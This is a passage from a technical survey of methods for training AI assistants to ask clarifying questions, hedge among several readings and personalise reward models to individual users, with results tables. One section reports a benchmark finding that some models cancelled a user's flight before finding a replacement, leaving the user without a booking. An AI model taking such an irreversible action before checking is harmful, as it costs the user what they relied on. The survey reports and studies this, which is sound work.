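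The gain from asking at all is harder to interpret. Asking also helped on questions that annotators had marked as unambiguous, where Llama 2's F1 rose from 25.4 to 38.3. The simulated user had seen the expected answer, so its replies probably contained hints that a real user could not have given. The researchers discarded replies that stated the answer, but the remaining replies could still have narrowed down the possibilities.

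The system that chose whether to ask a clarifying question asked one on roughly 60% of questions and lost most of the benefit. The paper's abstract reports a 3% improvement over existing methods in judging when to ask. With Llama 2, the system was 61.9% accurate at recognising when a direct answer would do, compared with 60.1% and 57.7% for two rival methods and 55.4% for asking equally often but at random. Measured against the annotators' own ambiguity labels, it was 53.7% accurate, compared with 59.0% for one of the rivals and about 60% for calling every question ambiguous.

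Human labels may be the wrong target, though, because whether a model should ask depends on what it knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has a different answer for each film version. A model that knows both casts should ask which film the user means, but one that knows only one cast may be unable to use the reply, so asking could waste the user's time.

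Results from Zhang, Knox and Choi fit this view. They taught models to write clarifying questions using requests that people had marked as ambiguous and requests to which Llama 2 gave varying answers. After double-turn training, Llama 2 scored 25.9 with the first set, 28.3 with the second and 32.8 with both. The second set had a smaller advantage for Llama 3 and Gemma, whose own uncertainties it did not reflect. Developers should therefore look for ambiguity in the assistant's own answers as well as in the raters' labels.

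### Rewarding what the reply reveals

Double-turn scoring gives a question credit only if the final answer is right, so a good question gets none if the model then makes a mistake, and a vague one gets full credit if the model guesses correctly. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (September 2026), Li, Wu and Meng describe CIGAsk, a method that rewards the question separately, according to how much the user's reply helps.

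To measure this, a frozen copy of the starting model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply removed. The information gain is

IG = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

In one example from the paper, a user requests an operating loss carryforward, which a company's accounts list for both 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, and the correct answer is 73,260. A model that Li and colleagues had only prompted asked for more context, and when the user restated the request, it answered 131,028. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the correct figure.

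Suppose the frozen model gives 73,260 a probability of 0.2 without the reply and 0.8 with it. The gain is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the reply is only a restatement and leaves the probability at 0.2, the gain is zero. CIGAsk limits each gain to the range from −0.5 to 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the useful question earns about 0.42 and the vague one earns nothing.

Information gain alone cannot teach the assistant when to ask, because a conversation without questions has no gain to measure. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus based on whether annotators labelled the request ambiguous:

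| | Assistant asks | Assistant answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The third part of the reward is the accuracy of the final answer, from 0 to 1. Asking about the period and then answering correctly earns 1 + 0.42 + 0.3 = 1.72. Guessing the right year without asking earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and guessing wrongly earns −0.3. The training algorithm samples five conversations for each request, compares their rewards and reinforces the better conversations. It credits the information gain to the question and the other rewards to the whole conversation.

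Li and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, with GPT-4o simulating the user. On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents, they removed parts of the reward in turn to see what each contributed. The table gives results for the larger version, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Training reward | F1 (0 to 1) | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
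| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Without information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Answer accuracy only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

The bonus is mainly what gets the model to ask, while information gain makes its questions more useful. Before this training, the model had learned from about 1,300 example conversations containing clarifying questions and still never asked one. Forcing an untrained model to ask every time lowered its F1 to 0.177, from 0.312 when it answered directly, so the quality of the question matters a great deal.

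Only about 16% of PACIFIC requests are ambiguous. If the test set has the same proportion, a 26% rate of unnecessary questions means that about six in ten of the model's questions went to users whose request was already clear. The reward helps explain this, because it subtracts 0.3 for asking about a clear request but adds back more than 0.3 when the information gain is above 1. The simulated user knows the full intent, so even an unnecessary question can draw out a helpful reply. A developer could reduce this incentive by rewarding information gain only on ambiguous requests, though Li and colleagues do not report testing that.

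The trained model may also ask too few questions on unfamiliar material. On NQ Open, the collection of search queries from which AmbigQA was built, it asked a clarifying question on only 9.4% of requests. AmbigQA's annotators found more than one reading in about 56% of the queries they checked, so the low rate may not be the welcome restraint that Li and colleagues take it to be. The main results also come from a single training run per model with a cooperative simulated user. Real users may misunderstand a question, ignore it or reply "whichever".

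### Questions for assistants that use tools

Tasks such as booking flights or processing returns don't produce a single short answer to check. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (presented at the machine-learning conference ICML), Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead use the user's full goal as the target. They train a separate small model, the clarifier, that monitors the assistant's work. After the assistant calls a tool and receives the result, the clarifier can ask the user a question or do nothing.

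The clarifier's reward is the increase in the average log-probability of the word fragments in the written goal after the exchange. Staying silent gives a reward of zero. A question that only adds distracting text can make the goal harder to predict, which makes the reward negative, so the reward discourages needless questions without needing ambiguity labels. Partway through training, the average reward was about 0.15, meaning an exchange typically made each fragment of the goal about 16% more probable.

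If the simulated user described the whole goal in response to "Can you tell me more?", the clarifier would learn to ask that. Deng and colleagues therefore used a simulated user that reveals a detail only when the question is specific and relevant.

The clarifier was trained on retail tasks from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, and tested on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. It asked about 1.2 questions per task and raised the average success rate of five assistants from 23.6% to 27.3%. An untrained clarifier with more than four times as many parameters asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate slightly, to 23.0%.

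The improvement is modest, and the test sets are small. The 5.4-point gain on the airline tasks amounts to fewer than three extra successes out of 50, and the 1.4-point gain on the retail tasks amounts to fewer than two out of 115. The gain also came mostly from some of the assistants. With DeepSeek-V3.2, success rose from 33.3% to 39.7%, but the untrained clarifier reached 39.6%, so training mainly reduced the number of questions asked.

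Ambiguity caused few of the failures of Qwen3-8B, the weakest assistant tested with complete instructions. It succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions and only 18.0% with complete ones. The clarifier raised its success rate on vague instructions to 17.8%, which left almost nothing more to gain from asking. Before training anything, a developer can compare an assistant's success rates with vague and complete instructions. If complete instructions barely help, the assistant has problems that questions will not solve.

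When Deng and colleagues raised the limit on questions per task, average success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They also tried rewarding the clarifier based on an AI judge's assessment of each question instead of information gain. This worked as well as information gain on retail tasks but reached only 8.0% on airline tasks, compared with 17.3% for information gain and 14.3% for no clarifier.

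CIGAsk and this clarifier use different models to measure information gain. Deng and colleagues use the model they are training, while Li and colleagues use a frozen copy. When Li and colleagues tried the model in training instead, F1 on PACIFIC fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests. They argue that the reward drifts as the model changes. Deng and colleagues saw no such collapse, perhaps because their task and training set-up differ. Still, a frozen copy seems the safer default.

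Both rewards need a known target, which preference data rarely has. For example, nobody can write down the single correct explanation of Schrodinger's cat. The closest substitute is probably the answer that raters prefer once the request says which reading is meant. The restated-request test already collects this. The developer could reward a question about the audience if the user's reply makes the plain answer more likely for the parent and the technical one more likely for the physics student. The experiments described here used factual answers or written goals as targets, so this extension would need its own test.

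### Training a hedged answer

A hedged answer saves the user from answering a clarifying question. Raters may also prefer it in ordinary comparisons, as they did the mixed answer about the cat, because each rater can find their own reading in it.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train a model to write a short list that pairs each reading of a request with its answer. In one example, the user asks "What other state ruled it?" after a passage about the history of Silesia and a question about when Bohemia ruled there. The user could mean the state before Bohemia, the state after it or the one in the 14th century, so the model lists all three with their answers.

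The training data consists of requests and their acceptable answers, with no written readings or clarifying questions. The method, IntentRL, pairs each answer in the model's list with at most one expected answer and adds up how closely the pairs match. It then uses two rewards:

ambiguous request: reward = total match / number of expected answers

clear request: reward = total match / number of answers the model gave

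If the model lists two of the three expected states and one wrong state, it earns 2/3. It would earn the same without the wrong state, so adding wrong states to the list doesn't lower the reward on an ambiguous request. On a clear request, adding one unnecessary alternative to the correct answer cuts the reward from 1 to 1/2. The model therefore learns to keep its lists short from clear requests, and the instructions also limit it to five readings.

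Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on two kinds of task. On questions about passages like the one about Silesia, the share of ambiguous requests for which the model found every expected answer rose from 45.5% to 61.0%. On Ambrosia, where the model translates requests into database queries, the share rose from 3.8% to 74.1%. GPT-5.4, a much larger model which they prompted but did not train, scored 16.0% at its highest reasoning setting.

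Much of that advantage comes from training on the same kind of data. IntentRL found every answer for 49.1% of requests on a second database benchmark that it had not been trained on, compared with 38.2% for the best prompted model tested there. This lead is still useful for a small model, and it suggests that developers should train this behaviour instead of relying on instructions alone.

The trained model still lists too many answers. On clear questions about passages, only 40.7% of its answers matched the expected one, almost the same as before training. The researchers had repeated the ambiguous examples until they outnumbered the clear ones by three to one. Without this repetition, the figure for clear questions rose to 82.1%, but the model found every answer for only 15.5% of ambiguous ones. Developers can therefore adjust how readily the assistant hedges by changing the mix of training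 examples, and they should consider how often real requests are ambiguous when they set it.

Saparina and Lapata point out that acceptable answers are easy to collect because they emerge when annotators disagree. But some disagreements in preference data come from errors in an answer, as the earlier table of causes showed. If the developer assumes that every answer a rater chose reflects a valid reading, the reward will train the assistant to present mistakes as legitimate alternatives. The developer should first confirm that raters agree on each answer once the request states the reading behind it.

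### When listing beats asking

The choice between a list and a question depends partly on how much each one costs the user. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, build both costs into one reward:

reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the final answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. α is the penalty for asking a question, and β is the penalty for each word. Asking is better than answering directly if it raises expected accuracy by more than α. A list is better than answering directly if it raises expected accuracy by more than β times the number of words it adds.

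The same reward shows when a list beats a question. Suppose that there are k readings, that each needs an answer of L words, and that both approaches are equally accurate. The list is longer by (k − 1) × L words, so it wins when

β × (k − 1) × L < α

With α = 20 and β = 0.7, the list can add at most 28 words. Two answers of 20 words each fit, but four do not. If each answer is a single name or date, even five readings take few words to list. A list also suits users who cannot easily reply, but someone listening to a voice assistant in a car may prefer a quick question.

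Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model, to adjust to two penalties stated in its instructions, one for asking a question and one for each word. For each request, they chose the action with the best average reward across all the readings. Averaging stops the model from learning to guess just because one guess happened to be right. On AmbigQA, the trained model asked questions 55% of the time when the penalty for a question was 0, and 18% when it was 20. It listed answers to several readings 29% of the time when the penalty per word was 0.1, and 9% when it was 5.

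Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers prompted without further training, listed several answers in 58–67% of cases regardless of the penalty per word. It was more accurate than the trained model on ambiguous questions, with an F1 of 30.6 against 19.9, but its average reward was far lower, at −19.9 against 6.6. That result depends on the penalties chosen. At the highest setting, a 20-word answer loses 100 points, as many as perfect accuracy earns. A developer whose users don't mind reading longer answers would have less reason to penalise Gemini for listing several.

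The trained model was better at adjusting its overall habits than at choosing the best action for a particular request. When a change in the penalty for asking a question changed the best action on AmbigQA, the model switched correctly 45% of the time. When the change was in the penalty per word, it did so only 9% of the time. Berant and colleagues also set the penalties themselves and leave learning them from users to future work.

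A direct comparison of listing and asking would be stronger evidence than the reward formula. Saparina and Lapata report that their lists scored 83.0 for similarity to the expected answers, while ACT, an earlier method that asks questions, scored 75.1. However, the two methods used different base models, so the gap may have little to do with listing or asking.

### When a list fails

Some requests have too many readings to answer together. About 7% of AmbigQA questions have more than five, and one has 41. The user would have to search a list that long for the answer they need, while one question, such as "Which year do you mean?", can rule out most of the readings.

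Readings can also conflict so that no single answer can combine them. A request to a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" may apply the budget to both genres or only to the thrillers. The assistant can show a labelled query for each reading, as IntentRL does, but it cannot merge them into one query that satisfies users who meant different things. If another program requires a single query, someone has to choose between the readings.

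Answering several readings at once works less well for long tasks. Two sentences about soccer and two about American football are easy to skim, but few people want two complete business plans because the assistant was unsure which country they meant. The word count in the reward reflects only part of this burden, since the user also has to work out where the versions differ. For a long task, the assistant should usually ask first or offer a short outline of each version before writing the full text.

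Lists are least suitable when the assistant acts instead of writing, because it can describe two possible flights but should not book both. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of simulated tasks to test whether assistants hold back when they should. In one version of each task, the assistant has everything it needs and should act. The other version contains a single change, such as an ambiguous instruction, conflicting records or a broken tool, so the assistant should refuse or ask. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero.

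The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 scored below 50%. Ambiguous instructions are only one of the eight kinds of trigger, so these figures don't measure how well models handle ambiguity in particular. They do show that strong models often fail to tell when they should stop.

Some models failed by acting before they raised a problem. Liu and colleagues observed that when asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, some models cancelled the flight, found no suitable replacement and only then told the user, who was left without a flight. Their scoring gives no credit to a model that expresses doubt while carrying out the action, because the user still loses the booking.

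The timing of the question therefore matters as much as its content. The clarifier that Deng and colleagues trained asks a question only after a tool call has returned a result. That is early enough to correct a failed search, but too late to prevent a cancellation. Before taking any action that cannot be undone, the assistant should check the details it can look up and ask about those that only the user knows.

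## Building a reward model that depends on the user

Suppose that a request already says who the explanation is for, yet raters still disagree about the answers, and each repeats the same choice weeks later. A clarifying question about the request cannot settle this, because the request is already clear. The reward model has to take account of whose preference it is predicting. Its score changes from r(x, y), for a request x and an answer y, to r(x, y, u), where u represents the user. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

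P(user u prefers A to B) = logistic(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u))

A developer usually has many comparisons from raters but few or none from the people who will use the assistant. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) therefore splits each person's comparisons into a reference set, which the model uses to infer what the person likes, and a target set, which tests whether it can predict their choices. A practical design needs only a small reference set, so it has to learn as much as possible from other people's comparisons.

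### One model for each user, or for each group

A developer could train a separate reward model on each user's comparisons. The models would share nothing, so each new user would have to supply enough data to train a whole model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) compared this design with a pooled model on two datasets, PRISM and Attributes. The separate models did badly because they could not use what people have in common.

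In *EXACT*, Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) also tried separate models for PRISM users. Each user got an adapter, a small set of extra weights for a shared language model, trained on about 16 of that user's comparisons. With three language models, the adapters predicted 50–59% of the users' other choices. Pasting the user's past choices into the prompt instead of training an adapter worked better with all three.

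Grouping similar users is a compromise between one reward model for everyone and one for each user. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes training one reward model per cluster and assigning each user to the cluster whose model best predicts their choices. A new user then needs only enough comparisons to identify the right cluster. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) tried this with 21 raters of Reddit summaries. A pooled model predicted 52.1% of choices, and the models for two clusters predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three figures are so close to chance that they are weak evidence about whether clustering works.

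### A learned vector for each user

Most designs instead share one large model and give each user a vector, which is a short list of numbers. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) presents P-RLHF, a method that places the user's vector before the request, where the language model processes it like a few extra words. Part of the vector comes from the user's identifier and part from any written information about them.

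P-RLHF trains on a mixture of two losses:

loss = a × (loss with the user's own identifier) + (1 − a) × (loss with identifier 0)

The number a sets the balance between the two losses. Both use the same comparisons, but the second treats them all as if they came from one generic user with the identifier 0. The first loss trains the model to capture how people differ, and the second trains it to behave sensibly for someone it knows nothing about.

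The version called P-DPO uses direct preference optimisation, so the user's vector feeds straight into the assistant and the developer needs no separate reward model. The same mixture also works with other training objectives. The main drawback is that the assistant treats a new user as the generic user until the developer has collected some of their comparisons and trained a vector for them.

### Inferring the vector from past choices

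Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) removed that extra round of training in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. Their method, VPL, uses an encoder network that takes several comparisons by one person and outputs a probability distribution over a latent vector z. A second network, the decoder, scores answers with r(x, y, z). All users share both networks, so a new user only has to make a few comparisons for the encoder to estimate their z.

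VPL trains the two networks together to maximise

average log P(choice | x, z) − κ × KL(encoder's distribution for this user, standard normal distribution)

The first term rewards accurate predictions. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed bell curve centred on zero, and κ sets the size of the penalty for that gap. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising an arbitrary code for each rater, which would be useless for anyone new.

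Because the encoder outputs a distribution, it also shows how uncertain the model is about a user's preferences. Poddar and colleagues use this uncertainty to choose which comparisons to request. For example, if a user's first few choices show that they like detail, the next pair could test whether they prefer a formal tone.

Poddar and colleagues also had to deal with the scale of the scores. For a user who always picks the shorter answer, a gap of 5 between the two scores fits their choices almost as well as a gap of 50. Different users' scores can therefore cover very different ranges, which makes it harder to train one assistant for all of them. VPL keeps the scores within bounds with a pairwise classification scheme.

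The paper reports that VPL beat earlier methods by 10–25% on language tasks with conflicting preferences. In later results based on choices by real visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing AI models, VPL did worse than a pooled model.

### When the model ignores the user

One likely reason is that VPL can learn to ignore z. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that the encoder sometimes gives every user the same distribution, a failure known as posterior collapse. The decoder then predicts choices from the text alone, as a pooled model does.

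Kim and Kim suggest two causes. First, long answers and noisy choices are hard to compress into one vector, so z carries little useful information early in training and the decoder learns to ignore it. Second, the decoder has the full text of the request and the answer, which is enough to predict many choices. Once the decoder ignores z, the encoder can reduce the KL penalty to zero by outputting the standard bell curve for every user, and nothing in the objective reverses this.

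Kim and Kim detect the problem by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in each of a user's comparisons, which creates a fictitious user with exactly the opposite preferences. A collapsed encoder gives both users the same output. In a simple test where some users preferred descriptions of dogs and others preferred descriptions of cats, an encoder that had not collapsed gave the real and fictitious users opposite means and the same variance.

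Their repair, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), builds this pattern into training. Write μ for the encoder's mean and ℓ for the logarithm of its variance. SPL adds the loss

½ × (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η × ½ × (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

The function cos ranges from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions to 1 for vectors that point the same way, and η sets the weight of the second part. The first part is 1 if the encoder gives the real and fictitious users the same non-zero mean, and 0 if it gives them opposite means. The second part keeps the variances similar, since the preferences of two people who disagree completely may be equally easy to infer.

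SPL also reshapes the encoder's bell curve into a more flexible distribution, using separate inputs for information that reverses when the choices are swapped and information that stays the same. Its decoder relies more on z when the user's preference is clear than when it is uncertain.

The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly. In the datasets with two and four user types, each simulated user chooses according to GPT-4's scores for a single quality, such as honesty or helpfulness.

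| Dataset and model | Pooled | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs or cats, 3 billion parameters | 57.5 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Dogs or cats, 8 billion | 60.7 | 75.3 | 100.0 |
| Two types, 3 billion | 62.3 | 62.4 | 63.3 |
| Two types, 8 billion | 62.6 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| Four types, 3 billion | 57.1 | 57.0 | 61.6 |
| Four types, 8 billion | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

With four types, VPL collapsed completely at every penalty weight tested, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. SPL did not collapse at any of them and added less than 2% to the computing time.

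The results for two types show that z can vary between users without helping to predict what they want, so it is risky to rely on z alone as evidence. At the setting in the table, about 90% of VPL's latent dimensions varied between users, yet its accuracy was almost the same as the pooled model's. SPL's gains are modest even for simulated users who follow a fixed rule, and real users are less consistent.

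The swap test takes very little work, and developers could adapt it to any design that infers preferences from past choices. If reversing a user's history barely changes the model's predictions, the model is not personalising, however accurate it is overall.

### Weights on a few shared reward functions

Park and colleagues propose a simpler structure. The model learns a small number k of reward functions from everyone's comparisons, and each user has one weight for each function:

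r(x, y, u) = w_u1 × f_1(x, y) + … + w_uk × f_k(x, y)

A separate linear model for each user might need a weight for every feature that the language model extracts from an answer, which can mean thousands of weights. With shared functions, a new user may need only a handful. Researchers call models that share functions in this way low-rank.

Suppose two shared functions score each answer, one for brevity and one for depth. The plain answer about Schrodinger's cat scores 3 for brevity and 1 for depth, and the technical answer scores 1 and 2. Ruth's weights are 1 for brevity and 0.5 for depth, so the plain answer gets 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 and the technical one gets 1 + 1 = 2. Karim's weights are 0.5 and 2, so the plain answer gets 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 and the technical one gets 0.5 + 4 = 4.5. Each answer's brevity and depth scores are the same for both users, but their weights rank the plain answer higher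 for Ruth and the technical one higher for Karim.

Ines is new, so the model starts her at the average of Ruth's and Karim's weights, 0.75 and 1.25. She then makes three comparisons about other topics. Each time, she picks an answer that scores one point lower for brevity and one point higher for depth. To update her weights, the model maximises

Σ log P(her choice) − ½ × (squared distance from the starting weights)

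The second term stops the weights from moving too far on so little evidence. The table shows the result after each choice.

| Past choices | Brevity weight | Depth weight | Probability that Ines prefers the technical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.51 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1.78 | 79% |

Three consistent choices are enough to change the model's recommendation. But if Ines had picked the shorter answer in one of the three, the probability would be only 48%, close to where it started. Someone who follows their usual preference 92% of the time has about a 22% chance of departing from it at least once in three choices, and the chance rises to about 71% for someone who follows it 66% of the time. The repeats collected earlier therefore help the developer decide how many choices to request from each new user.

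*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* presents PReF, a method that uses low-rank reward functions. When users had answered fewer than ten questions, PReF predicted their preferences 10–15% better than a pooled model on AUC-ROC, a standard score for how well a model ranks things. The tests included real users' preferences from PRISM. *LoRe* (2025) also uses low-rank reward functions. It reports that its approach made better predictions for new users than the methods it was compared with, and that it remains effective as the number of users grows.

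Low-rank models can only represent tastes that the shared functions cover. Park and colleagues assume that the training users' weights vary in every direction, so that the data contains information about each function. If all the raters felt the same way about formality, the model could not learn from their data how people differ over it, and a new user with an unusual taste for formal prose would look like someone with no particular preference.

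### Adapting from examples in the input

Language models can often pick up a task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, apply this to preferences. Their simplified model makes the prediction

P(user prefers A to B) = logistic((1/N) × Σ_j z_j × (d_jᵀ U d_new))

N is the number of past comparisons, d_j is the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison j, and z_j is +1 or −1 depending on which answer the user chose. The vector d_new is the same difference for the new pair. The matrix U is the same for all users and determines how informative one feature difference is about another. Each past choice is therefore a vote on the new pair, and counts for more when the two pairs differ in similar ways.

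In the example, each of Ines's chosen answers differs from the rejected one by −1 for brevity and +1 for depth. The technical answer about the cat differs from the plain one by −2 for brevity and +1 for depth. If U leaves the features unchanged, each past choice contributes (−1 × −2) + (1 × 1) = 3, and the predicted probability of choosing the technical answer is logistic(3), or 95%.

Sun and colleagues prove that this simplified model can remain wrong about some new users even with unlimited comparisons. Someone who cares twice as much about depth doesn't choose the deeper answer twice as often, because the rate at which they choose it levels off as it approaches 100%. The model applies one fixed linear rule to the average choice, and no such rule can correct for this levelling off at every strength of preference.

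The paper presents this as a limit on what any such model can learn from binary choices, but the theorem covers only a single-layer transformer with a simplified attention mechanism. In the same set-up, ordinary logistic regression would recover a user's weights from enough varied choices. The proof therefore shows a weakness in one way of using the labels and does not establish what other models could learn from them.

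Sun and colleagues propose adding response times, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Under a standard model of decision-making,

gap between the two scores = ½ × (average choice / average response time)

They tested this on 42 people choosing between pairs of food items, using GPT-2, a small language model, to predict the choices of people left out of training. Adding response times raised accuracy from 58.1% to 60.5% with 4 past choices, from 62.5% to 66.7% with 8, and from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16.

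Response times would be harder to use for an assistant's answers. The time someone takes to compare two explanations depends heavily on their length and the person's reading speed. The theory also averages response times over several people with the same preferences, but a developer serving one new user has only that person's times.

### Judges that write their own criteria

A vector or a set of weights is hard for a person to check. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model that writes out its reasoning. For each request, the model takes three of the user's past comparisons and any stated preferences. It writes a short description of the user, lists weighted criteria for the request and scores each candidate answer against them.

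P-GenRM's criteria for the same user can change with the request. In one example, it gives 10 of its 100 points to creativity and depth when the user asks for music recommendations, and 15 to openness and philosophical engagement when the user asks about moral responsibility. The model infers these weights, so a developer would still need to check whether the user agrees with them.

Training has three stages. P-GenRM first learns from examples of personalised scoring written by OpenAI's o3 model, after the researchers have filtered them. It then practises with the reward

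0.5 × (how well its criteria cover the user's preferences) + 1 × (whether it scored the chosen answer higher)

An AI judge supplies the first number, from 0 to 1. The last stage gradually adds harder pairs and drops the first part of the reward.

To see how much history P-GenRM needs, Zhang and colleagues trained versions with different numbers of past comparisons and tested them on Chatbot Arena data from 131 users.

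| Past comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

The standard errors are about two points, so the improvement from two comparisons to three is probably real. The plateau after three may mean only that this model cannot use a fourth comparison, not that three reveal all of a person's preferences.

P-GenRM can also draw on similar users. The researchers sorted past users into 50 groups, and the model finds the group nearest to a new user and scores the answers again from the viewpoint of several people in it. Combining eight scores based on the user's own history with four from similar users raised accuracy from 72.7% to 74.3%. Eight scores from similar users alone gave 66.9%, so similar users' preferences worked better as a supplement to the user's own than as a replacement.

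### What a new user has to supply

The table compares the designs. Those with fewer user-specific parts generally need less data from each new user, but the figures come from different datasets, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Design | What everyone shares | What each user has | What a new user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Nothing, or only a base model | A reward model or adapter | More than about 16 comparisons, judging by PRISM |
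| Clusters | One model per cluster | A cluster | Enough comparisons to find the cluster |
| P-RLHF | The language model and a generic vector | A trained vector | Nothing for generic answers, or comparisons and further training |
| VPL and SPL | An encoder and a decoder | An inferred vector | A few comparisons |
| PReF and LoRe | A few reward functions | One weight per function | Under ten answers in PReF's tests |
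| In-context adaptation | A transformer | Examples in the input | 4 to 16 choices in the food test |
| P-GenRM | The judge | A description and criteria | Three comparisons |

Even three comparisons are a burden, because people open an assistant to get something done and choosing between pairs of answers delays them. Kim and Kim acknowledge that users may find such comparisons unnecessary, and they suggest learning from ordinary conversation instead. That would avoid the delay, but a user who shortens an answer or asks for more detail may be reacting to one task rather than expressing a lasting preference.

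Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on new users from LaMP-QA, a collection of personal questions from online forums. Given three past interactions per user, P-GenRM ranked six AI models by the quality of their answers. The researchers compared its rankings with those of three AI judges that were given each user's stated needs. P-GenRM's average rank correlation with the judges was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a general model with 235 billion parameters. With only six models to rank in each of three categories, swapping two neighbouring models in one category would change the average by that much. The result is encouraging for a model with 8 billion parameters, but it is weak evidence that P-GenRM predicts new users' preferences better than the larger model.

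### From the score to the answer

A personalised score helps the user only if it changes what the assistant writes. The developer can use the scores to fine-tune the assistant, to choose among several generated answers, or to steer the assistant as it writes.

Fine-tuning a separate assistant for every user would be expensive, so most designs train one assistant that takes the user as an input. VPL's assistant receives z along with the request and is trained with many values of z. Zhang and colleagues used P-GenRM's judgements to train an 8-billion-parameter assistant that receives the user's past preferences in its prompt. On a five-point scale, three AI judges rated its personalisation at 3.35 after training, compared with 2.95 before and 3.16 for a 70-billion-parameter model without this training.

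Choosing among samples requires no change to the assistant. It writes several answers, the reward model scores each one for this user, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This suits low-rank models particularly well, because a new user needs only new weights on the shared functions. But the assistant still has to produce a suitable answer. If it writes the technical explanation of the cat 10% of the time, eight samples will include at least one only 57% of the time. Karim would often see a plain answer even if the reward model predicted his preferences perfectly.

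Steering the assistant as it writes avoids this problem. EXACT does so by adding a few words to the prompt. It starts with a list of 42 attributes, such as "formal", "concise" and "empathetic". For each of the user's past comparisons, it searches for a set A of three attributes that maximises

log P(chosen answer | request, A) − log P(rejected answer | request, A)

When a new request arrives, EXACT finds the most similar past request and adds that request's three attributes to the prompt. No reward model runs at that point, and the extra steps take about 5% of the total response time. Other methods steer the response by mixing the word probabilities of several models, which requires more computation.

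### Past choices and the next request

All these designs assume that a person's past choices predict what they will want from the next request. The assumption is strongest when a design represents each user with one fixed vector or set of weights, because the model then applies the same preferences to every topic.

Yu and colleagues challenge this with examples of people whose preferences seem to reverse. One rater preferred a numbered list for a request about cooking lasagne but flowing prose for one about last-minute revision. However, the rater may have wanted the more useful answer both times. The numbered lasagne answer gave ingredients and instructions, while the alternative said that there were many great recipes and the choice depended on taste.

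The test of EXACT itself is more informative. Choosing attributes from the most similar past request predicted choices better than using one set of attributes for everything the user asked. This suggests that preferences vary by topic, but the samples were small. On PRISM, EXACT predicted 66–67% of choices, compared with 55–59% when the language model had the user's history in its prompt. Each run covered ten users and only about 40 held-out comparisons. Yu and colleagues report that accuracy varied by about a percentage point or less between samples of different users, but chance alone should cause swings of several points with 40 comparisons, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

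EXACT and P-GenRM relax the assumption but don't remove it. EXACT still assumes that a user wants the same style for similar requests, and P-GenRM still infers its criteria from the user's past choices. The variance decomposition described earlier can help a developer decide whether the assumption is reasonable.

Past choices can also mislead a model when the user consistently interprets requests in the same way. A low-rank model would give a high weight for brevity to the primary-school teacher who assumes that every request comes from a beginner, and P-GenRM might describe her as someone who dislikes jargon. Both would predict her choices well while she was preparing lessons, but they could favour the wrong answer when she asked about quantum mechanics for her own degree. To reduce this risk, the developer should build the reference set from comparisons where the request specifies the intended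 reader.

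## Reward models for a divided population when the user is unknown

A user-conditioned reward model needs a user's identifier, profile or a few past choices. A first-time user without an account provides none of these. The developer still has to train the assistant on the votes of raters who disagree with each other, most of whom will never use it.

### Votes count wins, not benefits

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled model ranks answers by Borda count, or average win rate, and that this ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit. Suppose a student asks how to pay for college and the assistant could give any of three answers. The benefits in the table come from the paper's proof, and the answers are invented to fit them.

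| Answer | Benefit to each person | Average benefit | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: how to claim a grant | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 60% |
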